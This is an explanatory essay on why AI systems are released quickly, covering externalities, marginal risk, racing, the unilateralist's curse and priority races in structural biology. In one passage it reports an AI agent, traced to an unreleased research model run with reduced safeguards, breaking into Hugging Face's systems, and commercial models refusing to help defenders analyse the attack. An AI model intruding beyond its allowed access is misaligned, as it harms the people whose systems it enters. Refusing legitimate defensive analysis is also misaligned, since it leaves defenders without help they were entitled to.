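# Why AI systems are released quickly, and what uncoordinated release costs others

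## Releasing an AI system, and who bears the cost

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Engineers feed it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough to use. The weights are valuable because whoever has them can run and alter the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts.

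Releasing an AI system means making the system, or what is needed to build it, available outside the group that developed it. Hardly anyone but the developer has a say in that decision. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by eighteen people from rival camps, observed that a small number of for-profit companies had made most of the release decisions for highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. The developer also gets much of the reward for releasing early, while much of the possible harm falls on people who had no part in the decision and may never have heard of the developer.

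### What, to whom, when and how

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues divided a release into four choices: what to release, to whom, when and how. They were writing about access for outside researchers, as part of a proposal for a review board, but developers face the same choices when they release a system to the general public.

On the first choice, they separated assets that let people use an existing model from assets that help people build one. Weights let people use a model, as does access through a service such as an API (an interface that lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines). A paper, training code, training data and computing power help people build a model.

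| What the developer releases | What outsiders can do with it | Can the developer take it back? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an app or website | Use the model as the developer set it up | Yes | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through an API | Build the model into their own software | Yes | Claude 4 |
| Weights | Run the model on their own machines, alter it, pass it on | No | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
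| Weights, code and training data | All of that, and study or repeat the training | No | BLOOM |
| A paper only | Try to rebuild the system | No | Google's PaLM in 2022 |

Papers belong in the table because a well-funded group could in principle replicate a system, meaning rebuild it independently, from a detailed enough description. In practice, papers leave things out. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe one researcher's attempt to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the original code. He counted a reimplementation as a success if at least three quarters of the paper's claims held up. He succeeded with 63.5 percent of the papers, and with 85 percent when the original authors helped. Most people can't afford to train the largest models, however good the description.

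Liang and colleagues describe access to a model widening from colleagues whom the developer trusts, to applicants it approves, to everyone. When to widen access depends on the model's results in safety tests and on outside conditions, such as which other models exist. They favour staged release, in which each step waits until people have had time to look for harm and the model has met a safety standard. Deciding how to release a model includes deciding what happens afterwards, such as whether users can report faults and whether the developer tells them about changes.

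The choices interact. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot made its Kimi K3 model available through its own service, and it published the weights eleven days later. Anyone may download them, but Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run them. Far fewer people can therefore use the weights than can download them.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

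A model's weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, copies sit on private computers, rented cloud machines and other people's websites. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the original, which deters many casual users, but a determined user can get a copy from somebody who kept one.

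The developer also cannot see what people ask of a copy on a private machine, because the copy need not send any data back. Whoever holds the copy can remove the developer's safeguards. Further training on harmful examples can undo the model's refusals of harmful requests, and the holder can leave out the filters that detect and block misuse. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

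When access is restricted, the weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for misuse, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. Bateman and colleagues note that a hosted model loses this safety advantage without adequate monitoring. Commey lists ways around the restrictions: stealing the weights, training a copycat model on the hosted model's answers, and buying access through a middleman. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to do this, but defenders with little money often cannot.

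### What the developer gains

The first reward for an individual who releases an AI system is credit. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interview study of 14 open language-model projects, found people who wanted recognition, citations and better jobs, as well as people who wanted to serve a neglected language or give taxpayers something for their money. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted citations for papers at five leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that papers with public code had on average more than twice as many as papers without. This correlation may exist because stronger research groups share more code. A popular release can also lead directly to a job. OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger in February 2026 after he created OpenClaw, a free program that acts on its user's behalf (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer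 Peter Steinberg*).

Organisations gain users, standing, investment and staff by releasing models openly. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of the Chinese Qwen models alone, and a model that so many people build on can become an industry standard. An interviewee at SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, said that with only a private model, "no one will know how good your model is." A free model also lowers what rivals can charge for theirs.

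Recruitment also gives labs an incentive to release work quickly, because a lab that restricts publication may lose researchers. Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over roughly the same period, the company's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent to 18.6 percent. Rivals' pay and stock offers explain part of the fall, and nobody has separated the causes. But at least one researcher, Carlini, wrote in *career update* that he was leaving because it had become harder to get papers approved.

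A company also benefits from keeping its model weights private, because it retains subscription income, usage data and control over what others build. The share of conference papers with public code fell in 2025. Incentives favour releasing something early more reliably than they favour releasing everything.

### What everyone else pays

A negative externality is harm that an action does to people other than the one who decides on it. Suppose releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer and does 25 worth of harm to outsiders. A developer who counts only its own gain will release the system, for a net loss of 15 overall. This can happen without anyone being malicious or mistaken, even if the developer knows exactly how large the harm is.

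Commey writes the developer's payoff from release as U = π − χJ, where π is the developer's gain, J is the harm, and χ (chi) is the share of the harm that comes back to the developer, for example through lawsuits. With a gain of 10 and a harm of 25, the developer holds back only if χ is above 0.4, so the law could stop this release by making the developer bear just over 40% of the harm. There are reasons to expect a low χ in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms from AI are often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users, and that it remains uncertain whether existing liability law can cope.

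Misuse, such as fraud, break-ins and fake sexual images of real people, is the most visible part of the 25. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that when a new model makes cyberattacks easier, victims and institutions carry most of the cost, and developers do not fully account for it in their decisions. Even hospitals and banks that are never attacked have to spend money on defence, because they must patch their software faster once attackers have better tools. An early release also puts pressure on rivals to shorten their testing, because a company that delays its model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

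Publishing a model's weights also removes the option to wait, since they cannot be taken back, and this loss is easier to overlook. Suppose a release has a 70 percent chance of a net benefit of 20 to the world as a whole and a 30 percent chance of a net harm of 30. Releasing now is worth 5 on average (14 minus 9). If a few months of restricted access would reveal which case is real, and the delay would reduce the benefits by 2 on average, waiting is worth 12, or 7 more than releasing now, because the developer would publish only in the good case. Waiting has this advantage only if the developer learns enough from it and nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, and a developer can't count on either.

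### The case for openness

Outsiders also gain from releases, and the developer does not collect all of those gains either. These positive externalities lead to the opposite mistake, releasing too little. If a release would leave its developer 5 worse off and outsiders 25 better off, the developer will not go ahead, although the world would be 20 better off. Commey argues that a laboratory funded by subscriptions may restrict a model more than society would want, because it does not count what defenders lose without access to the model.

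*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the benefits, with caveats. Outsiders with the weights can look for faults that the developer missed, though they may not. Several kinds of research on how models work and fail require the weights, but others, such as tracing the source of a model's biases, require the training data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) found a significant rise in research activity among language-model researchers after Meta released LLaMA.

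Open weights also make AI cheaper and available to people the large companies serve badly. The Indonesian firm GoTo used an open model from Singapore to build a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Lower prices help small firms test their own defences, but they also help attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that one long run against a simulated computer network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

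If only a few companies hold capable models, they have the power to decide what the models may do and for whom. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this concentration of power as a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse, but acknowledges that wide release gives more people the chance to misuse a model. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to help competition among companies that build applications, but to do little to reduce concentration in the chip market.

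Restricted access to AI can hinder defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded steps of the attack. Commercial models refused because their safeguards flagged the attack code as an attack. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in to one of its unreleased research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards. One incident cannot show how often refusals obstruct defenders.

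### Marginal risk

The 25 in the example has to be the harm with the release minus the harm without it. If an equally powerful tool is already free to everyone, outsiders suffer the harm anyway and the release adds nothing. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. It is the right comparison for a single release because the developer's decision can change only the added risk.

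Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step test for the risk that open models add. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, shows what risk open models add, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier misuse studies against the test and found six incomplete.

Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives an example of the problem with assessing a model's risk without a baseline. In 2023, MIT researchers examined what a malicious user could learn from an open model about making a pandemic pathogen. They recommended against letting weights spread, but they had not compared the model with the internet. When the RAND research institute and OpenAI each made that comparison, people with a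 language model did not do significantly better than people with the internet alone.

Such findings go out of date quickly. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images but low for automated discovery of software flaws. In 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reported that recent frontier models had lowered the effort, cost and skill needed for a cyberattack.

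Release also adds more for some groups than for others. Commey supposes that, under restriction, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. In his model, attackers then have a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and defenders a 50 percent chance, so release adds more for the defenders if both groups find the model equally useful. Casual wrongdoers, who would hardly ever find a substitute on their own, gain almost the whole capability. The two waiting times are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones, and how much each group gains from the release of an actual model depends on them.

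People also disagree about whether to compare a release with a search engine, the best hosted model, or the best model that anyone can already download. Bateman and colleagues left that question open, but asked developers to weigh marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks. This seems fair, since a model that adds little danger because similar models exist may add little benefit for the same reason. A comparison on release day can also miss later changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users retrain models after release and may weaken their safeguards further. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

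## Why many separate decisions produce too much release

A developer that weighs only its own gains may release a system that does more harm than good. The problem gets worse when several developers can release similar systems, for two reasons. First, developers compete, so those who take their time lose ground. Second, developers disagree about how dangerous a system is, so even if they all want what is best for the world, the one that most underestimates the danger will go ahead. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would reduce the pressure from competition, but it wouldn't deter a developer that wrongly believes its system is harmless, because that developer expects to pay nothing.

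### Rivalry makes care expensive

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, set out the argument about rivalry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Testing a system, studying its likely social effects and fixing any problems found all take time and money. Delay is especially harmful to a company if the first to release a product gains the most. That first company can win customers who later find it a nuisance to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Scientists may compete instead for priority, the credit for publishing a result first.

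When one company shortens its testing and its rivals do the same, the first company loses the lead it gained. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if they all kept to a standard, but each does better by breaking it, given what it expects the others to do.

Some invented payoffs for a developer with one rival show the trap.

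| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 6 | 2 |
| Developer hurries | 8 | 4 |

The developer gets 2 more by hurrying, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each if neither hurried. These payoffs include only the companies' own gains and losses, so the harm to the public is additional.

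Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Companies cooperate more readily if they gain a lot when everyone is careful (the 6), lose little when only a rival hurries (the 2), gain little by hurrying alone (the 8) and suffer badly when everyone hurries (the 4). The fifth is trust. If fines or lawsuits cut the payoff from hurrying alone from 8 to 5, a developer does better by being careful as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two thirds. If the payoff when both hurry also fell from 4 to 1, the developer would do better by being careful whatever its rival did.

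Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, but according to Askell and colleagues, they don't race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of a failure. AI companies faced weaker versions of all three in 2019.

The argument holds only if being first is a real advantage, and it may not be. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clear, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this is true.

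### Would a big enough danger stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies might race even when the race could end in disaster for all of them. If a catastrophe would hit every developer no matter who caused it, coming first or second makes no difference to whether a developer suffers it. A developer's preference between the two positions therefore depends only on the prize for being first, however large the catastrophe is.

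Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. They model two companies that can see each other's capabilities and change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither company gains by changing its own part in it. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At middling risk both are, so a lot depends on what each company expects of the other. When the risk is high, restraint is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is.

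The two analyses seem to differ mainly on what one company achieves by pausing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lowers the danger it faces and can start again if its rival catches up. In a race for a single large prize, a company that pauses may lose the prize to another company and still face the same danger.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where companies can hide a new capability until they deploy it. They find that a longer delay before deployment makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. AI companies do keep unreleased models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Voicing support is easy, but each company would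 still have to check that the others had slowed down. Critics of the idea warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

### The unilateralist's curse

Too much would be released even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, or help somebody build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

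Too much can be released even when nobody in the group is selfish, because any member can publish alone, so the decision falls to whoever has the highest opinion of the idea. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In their historical example, many people in Australia could have released wild rabbits in 1859, and it took only one landowner, who expected "little harm", to start a plague.

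Let V* be the true value of a release to the world as a whole, benefits minus harms. If V* is negative, the release should not happen. Nobody knows V*, so each of N actors makes an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Each actor releases if its estimate is above zero.

1. For a harmful release, an actor correctly holds back if its error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which means d is at most −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is at most x. The actor then holds back with probability F(−V*).
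2. Because the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N.
3. At least one actor releases with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N.

If a release has V* = −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve on which about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor makes the wrong choice about 16 percent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes the wrong choice is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58 percent.

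| Number of actors able to release | Chance of a harmful release, no private reward | Chance with a private reward of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

The last column extends the formula to include self-interest, which the paper deliberately leaves out. Real developers both misjudge the harm and profit from release. A developer with a private reward of 0.5 goes ahead whenever its estimate plus 0.5 is above zero, so an error above 0.5 is now enough to cause a harmful release. The chance that one developer's error stays below that is F(0.5), or 0.691, so the chance that at least one of five developers releases is 1 − 0.691^5, or 84 percent. Two developers with this reward are about as likely to cause a harmful release as four without it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas observe in a footnote to an earlier version of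 the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that self-interested actors can go wrong either because their interests differ from the common good or because they overestimate what they will gain.

Better information makes a harmful release much less likely. If each actor's errors were half as large, the chance that at least one of five actors with no private reward makes a harmful release would fall from 58 percent to 11 percent. This is a reason to test a system before release even when no rival does the same.

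An advantage of having many independent actors is that a good release is less likely to be missed. If V* is +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 16 percent of the time, but five actors all do so only about once in 10,000 times. Whether more actors improve the overall outcome therefore depends on how many of the possible releases are good. If releases worth +1 and −1 are equally common, the average value per opportunity is 0.34 with one or two actors, 0.21 with five and 0.09 with ten, compared with 0.5 under perfect judgement.

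The unilateralist's curse is worst for releases that nobody can undo, such as open weights. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that reversible mistakes also waste resources and may do harm before anyone notices.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor that cares about the common good should become less willing to act alone when it knows that others could too. Its willingness should fall by enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to make this adjustment.

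The most obvious remedy is to share evidence and reasons. If the five actors in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. But actors may not know who the others are, and discussion takes time. If they disagree about whether to publish something dangerous, explaining it to everyone concerned may amount to publishing it. People can also hear all the same evidence and still disagree.

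An actor that cannot consult anyone can set a higher threshold for release. Its decision changes the outcome only if everyone else has held back, so it should estimate the release's value given that all the others rated it lower. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true values of possible releases also follow a standard normal distribution. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, at least one of four actors would make a release worth −1 about 9 percent of the time, down from 50 percent, and a release worth +1 about 94 percent of the time.

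The right threshold for release depends on how many others could act. An AI developer often can't know this, because rivals don't announce every model they have trained. Secrecy therefore hurts well-meaning developers as well as self-interested ones.

The remaining option is to defer to a group rule, such as a law or a majority vote, while continuing to disagree in private. In the example, five actors voting by majority would approve the harmful release only 3 percent of the time. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because it would leave one judge instead of five. Biology offers a precedent from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar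 agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Rules for deciding as a group are harder to design for AI. National laws recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. It is also unclear who should vote on a release. Researchers who thought a system too dangerous to build never built it, so a vote among those able to release it would exclude them and be biased towards release. It would also exclude nearly everyone the system might harm.

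### How well the model holds up

In the basic model, actors act on their first estimate. Sensible people would also take the others' restraint as a warning. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody acts, and the others' restraint no longer reveals what they believe. An actor could then reasonably go back to trusting its own estimate, but if every actor did so, restraint would be informative again and the same argument would repeat.

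Actors who can't talk to each other can make fewer bad releases by acting on good news only some of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which each actor privately sees a green or a red light, which is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose there are five such actors, and good and bad releases are equally likely and equally important. If everyone acts on a green light, a bad release goes ahead 76 percent of the time. The best rule they can all follow without talking is to act on a green light about 43 percent of the time. That cuts the chance of a bad release to 43 percent, but they now miss a good release 14 percent of the time. With a majority vote, they would be wrong in either direction only 10 percent of the time, so careful reasoning helps but works much less well than talking to the others.

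The assumption of independent errors probably makes the curse look worse than it is. AI developers use many of the same tests, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors came from a common source, five actors would make the harmful release about 41 percent of the time instead of 58 percent. If they all made exactly the same error, five actors would be no more likely to make the release than one. Shared errors also weaken the remedies, because a vote does little to correct a mistake that all the voters share.

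A more basic objection is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that habit, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so a principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. It also argues that people already know about the danger where caution is needed, as with weapons technology.

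Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support their argument. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference. They doubt that science is still too deferential, since scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first. This reply is stronger for AI than for whistleblowing. Ellsberg risked prison, whereas an AI developer that releases a system early can expect users, investment and praise. There is little sign of a general pressure against release that the curse would usefully offset.

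Institutions can also catch mistakes after somebody has acted. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on despite the doubts, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such checks are missing: rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He considered future AI, though not the AI of 2016, an example of all three. By the same reasoning, publishing weights calls for more caution than opening a hosted service to a few hundred users, because somebody can still stop the hosted release at a later stage.

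The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something. Suppose five actors must all agree to a release whose true value is +1. The chance that at least one of them wrongly objects is 58 percent, the same as the chance of a harmful release when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A rule that every developer must approve every release would therefore block too many releases. Similarly, a single developer can defeat an agreement to hold back by refusing to join.

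### When to release

Few developers plan to keep a useful system private forever, so they are often deciding when to release it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary preprint, models two companies whose systems get better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets the larger share of the market. A company's payoff is e^(−rt) × v × s, where v is the value of its system, s is its market share, and e^(−rt) discounts the payoff at rate r over the time t that it waits to release.

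In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release gets 70 percent of the market. A company with no rival would release at time 2.40, earlier than the best time for society, 2.64, because it ignores the harm to outsiders. With a rival, the first release comes at 0.38. At any later time, each company would rather lead than follow, so each tries to release just before the other. This pushes the first release earlier, until the system is so unfinished that leading is worth no more than following. Nearly nine tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 comes from rivalry, and the rest from ignoring the harm. If a third company joined and the first to release still took 70 percent, the first release would come at about 0.17.

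Other conclusions in the preprint do not follow from its model. Qi concludes that both companies release at time 0.38, but by the preprint's own formulas a company would earn 0.15 by releasing then and 0.21 by letting its rival go first and waiting until time 2.40. Qi also concludes that compulsory waiting periods backfire because companies would submit less finished systems for review. The proof does not support this, because a waiting period reduces the payoffs from releasing first and releasing second by the same proportion, so the companies would submit their systems at the same time as before.

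The assumption that a better system always does less harm is reasonable for faults such as wrong medical advice. But a better system can do more harm through misuse, because it may be more useful to a criminal. Extra months of development reduce that danger only if the developer spends them on safeguards.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models misuse directly, with a lab, an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks in the paper's calibration. A better AI model speeds up both sides, but the attacker still has fewer steps. In the simulations, improving the AI model available to both sides raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale and left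 the defender hardly better off. Giving the defender the newest AI model 24 weeks early brought the frequency back to 0.27.

Those numbers are rough, because Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how much each model helps either side. They used estimates from five simulated experts, all played by a language model. When they varied the estimates, giving defenders early access remained the best policy in at least 80 percent of runs. But they assumed that the lab values the defender's welfare in full, and that no other lab can release a comparable model. A lab that cares less about defenders would choose a shorter early-access window, or none.

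Leaving out the rival developer matters a great deal. Commey points out that early access protects people only if defenders finish using it before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need three months on average, attackers need just over a year to find a substitute, and the lab plans to publish after six months. With waiting times of the kind Commey uses, the defenders finish in time about 74 percent of the time. If another developer's plans to publish something similar cut the attackers' average wait to three months, the probability falls to 49 percent, even though the first lab has kept to its plan.

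## Structural biology and AlphaFold 3: what being first is worth

Competition hurries a release more when there is more to gain from coming first. The gain is hard to measure in AI, because no two systems are alike and companies rarely announce the projects they dropped after losing a race. It is easier to measure in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, because several teams often look for the same answer and a public archive records when each of them found it. The field also uses AlphaFold 3, an AI system whose release in 2024 set off a dispute over what its developer owed other scientists.

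Scientists rarely own what they discover, but universities, funders and prize committees reward them for priority, the credit for being first. This encourages scientists to share their findings, because they get no credit until they publish. It also discourages them from rechecking their work, because a rival could publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes Charles Darwin's complaint that naming a species after whoever described it first put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

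### The price of second place

Structural biologists upload the structures they solve to the Protein Data Bank, an archive that held nearly 150,000 of them by 2018. Most journals require the upload before they will publish a paper. The archive then withholds the data until about the day the paper appears, usually two to six months after the upload.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used that gap to find races. Suppose one team uploads a protein's structure in March and its data become public in July. If a second team uploads the same protein's structure in May, it must have finished its work without copying the first team's data. Scientists say the second team has been "scooped". There were 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

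Because both teams had finished, the difference in their later outcomes shows how much editors and readers reward being first. The comparison would mislead if the better laboratory usually won, but the winner was hard to predict from a team's experience or its university's standing, and Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could observe.

Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all. They still received a substantial share of the credit, with 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared, since it shrank to 4 percent after adjusting for the journal. Editors could therefore reduce the reward for being first, and some have tried. *eLife*, for instance, promises not to penalise a paper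 because a rival published something similar a few weeks or months earlier.

Losing a race also affects careers, with newcomers who lost receiving 34 percent fewer citations for their later work and veterans 16 percent fewer. The reward for winning depends on reputation too. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one took 65 percent of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one took 46 percent, less than the loser got.

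Structural biologists think the race is much harsher than this. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them what they would expect and compared their answers with the archive.

| | What scientists expected | What the archive shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, after they have submitted their paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

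People act on the penalty they expect, so the exaggerated figures may matter more for how they work than the true ones.

### One more month

*Race to the Bottom* contains a model of the choice a scientist faces once she has started a project. She decides how long to work on it, m. Her reward is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × C

where P is the project's potential, meaning how much the finished result would matter to other scientists, and Q(m) is the share of that potential she achieves in time m. As in Qi's model of release timing, the first term is the discount for delay. C is the credit she can expect, an average of the winner's and the loser's credit, weighted by her chance of winning. She does not know whether anyone else has started or how far they have got.

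Each extra month of work raises Q by less than the month before, and lowers C because a rival may finish during that month. She does best to stop when the percentage gain in quality from a little more work equals the percentage loss from the delay and the greater risk of coming second. Without a rival, she has no risk of coming second, so she works for longer.

An example shows how much the expected penalty matters. Suppose that a researcher can achieve 63 percent of a project's potential in one year and 86 percent in two, and that rewards lose about 10 percent of their value per year of delay. She has an equally able rival who started at an unknown time, up to six months before or after she did.

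| What both scientists believe | Months of work | Share of potential achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is working on it | 29 | 91% |
| There is a rival, and second place costs 21% of the credit | 17 | 75% |
| There is a rival, and second place costs 59% of the credit | 9 | 52% |

This example uses the true penalty and the penalty scientists expect, but the other numbers are invented. In this example, two rivals who learned the true penalty would spend nearly twice as long on their work.

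A project's potential, P, multiplies the scientist's reward whenever she stops, so it does not directly change the best time to stop. But promising projects attract more effort from other teams, which makes a rival more likely and gives her a reason to stop sooner. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their most important work least carefully.

### Rushing the proteins that matter most

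To test that prediction, Hill and Stein had to estimate how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They did this by predicting its citations from facts already known at that point, such as which organism it came from and how many papers discussed it. The archive supplied the dates and several measures of quality, such as how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. The archive calculates or checks these measures itself, so authors cannot inflate them.

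They then compared proteins near the top of the ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The promising proteins were over 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months faster, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

Part of the quality gap may arise because promising proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for their size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that worked to fill gaps in the known protein structures, provide a stronger check. They published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, against more than four fifths for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. The quality of their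 structures also fell as the proteins' potential rose, but less than half as steeply. If that decline reflects difficulty alone, competition explains the remaining 0.4 standard deviations of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because these groups mostly worked on simpler and less studied proteins.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Each was randomly assigned to read either that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing or that a rival was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to submit after 11 months, and the others after 17. The group expecting a rival also planned fewer checks, such as repeating the key experiments, but only 3.4 percent fewer. Answers from 8,237 researchers, most of them in other sciences, differed in the same direction. About one in twelve of the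 people who received the survey answered it, and people may act differently in a real race than they say they would in an imagined one.

Later teams recover most of the quality lost to racing. When Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best version that anyone eventually uploaded, about three quarters of the loss disappeared. But the second team usually has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch, and the first improvement arrives after 3.1 years on average. Scientists have spent between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars on repeat structures since 1971, depending on the price of a structure and on which repeats count. The top of that range includes tens of thousands of repeats that did not improve on the original, and without them the range is 1.5 to 3.3 billion.

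Competition also has benefits, since it makes people work harder and publish sooner, and Hill and Stein do not say how much of it would be best. They describe a custom that once limited the rush. A team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and other teams usually let that team solve the structure without competition. The custom died out as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce.

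### AlphaFold 3: a paper without the code

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, using structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, and other researchers adapted them to design new proteins and to predict how proteins fit together. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code or the weights. Scientists could use the system only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day.

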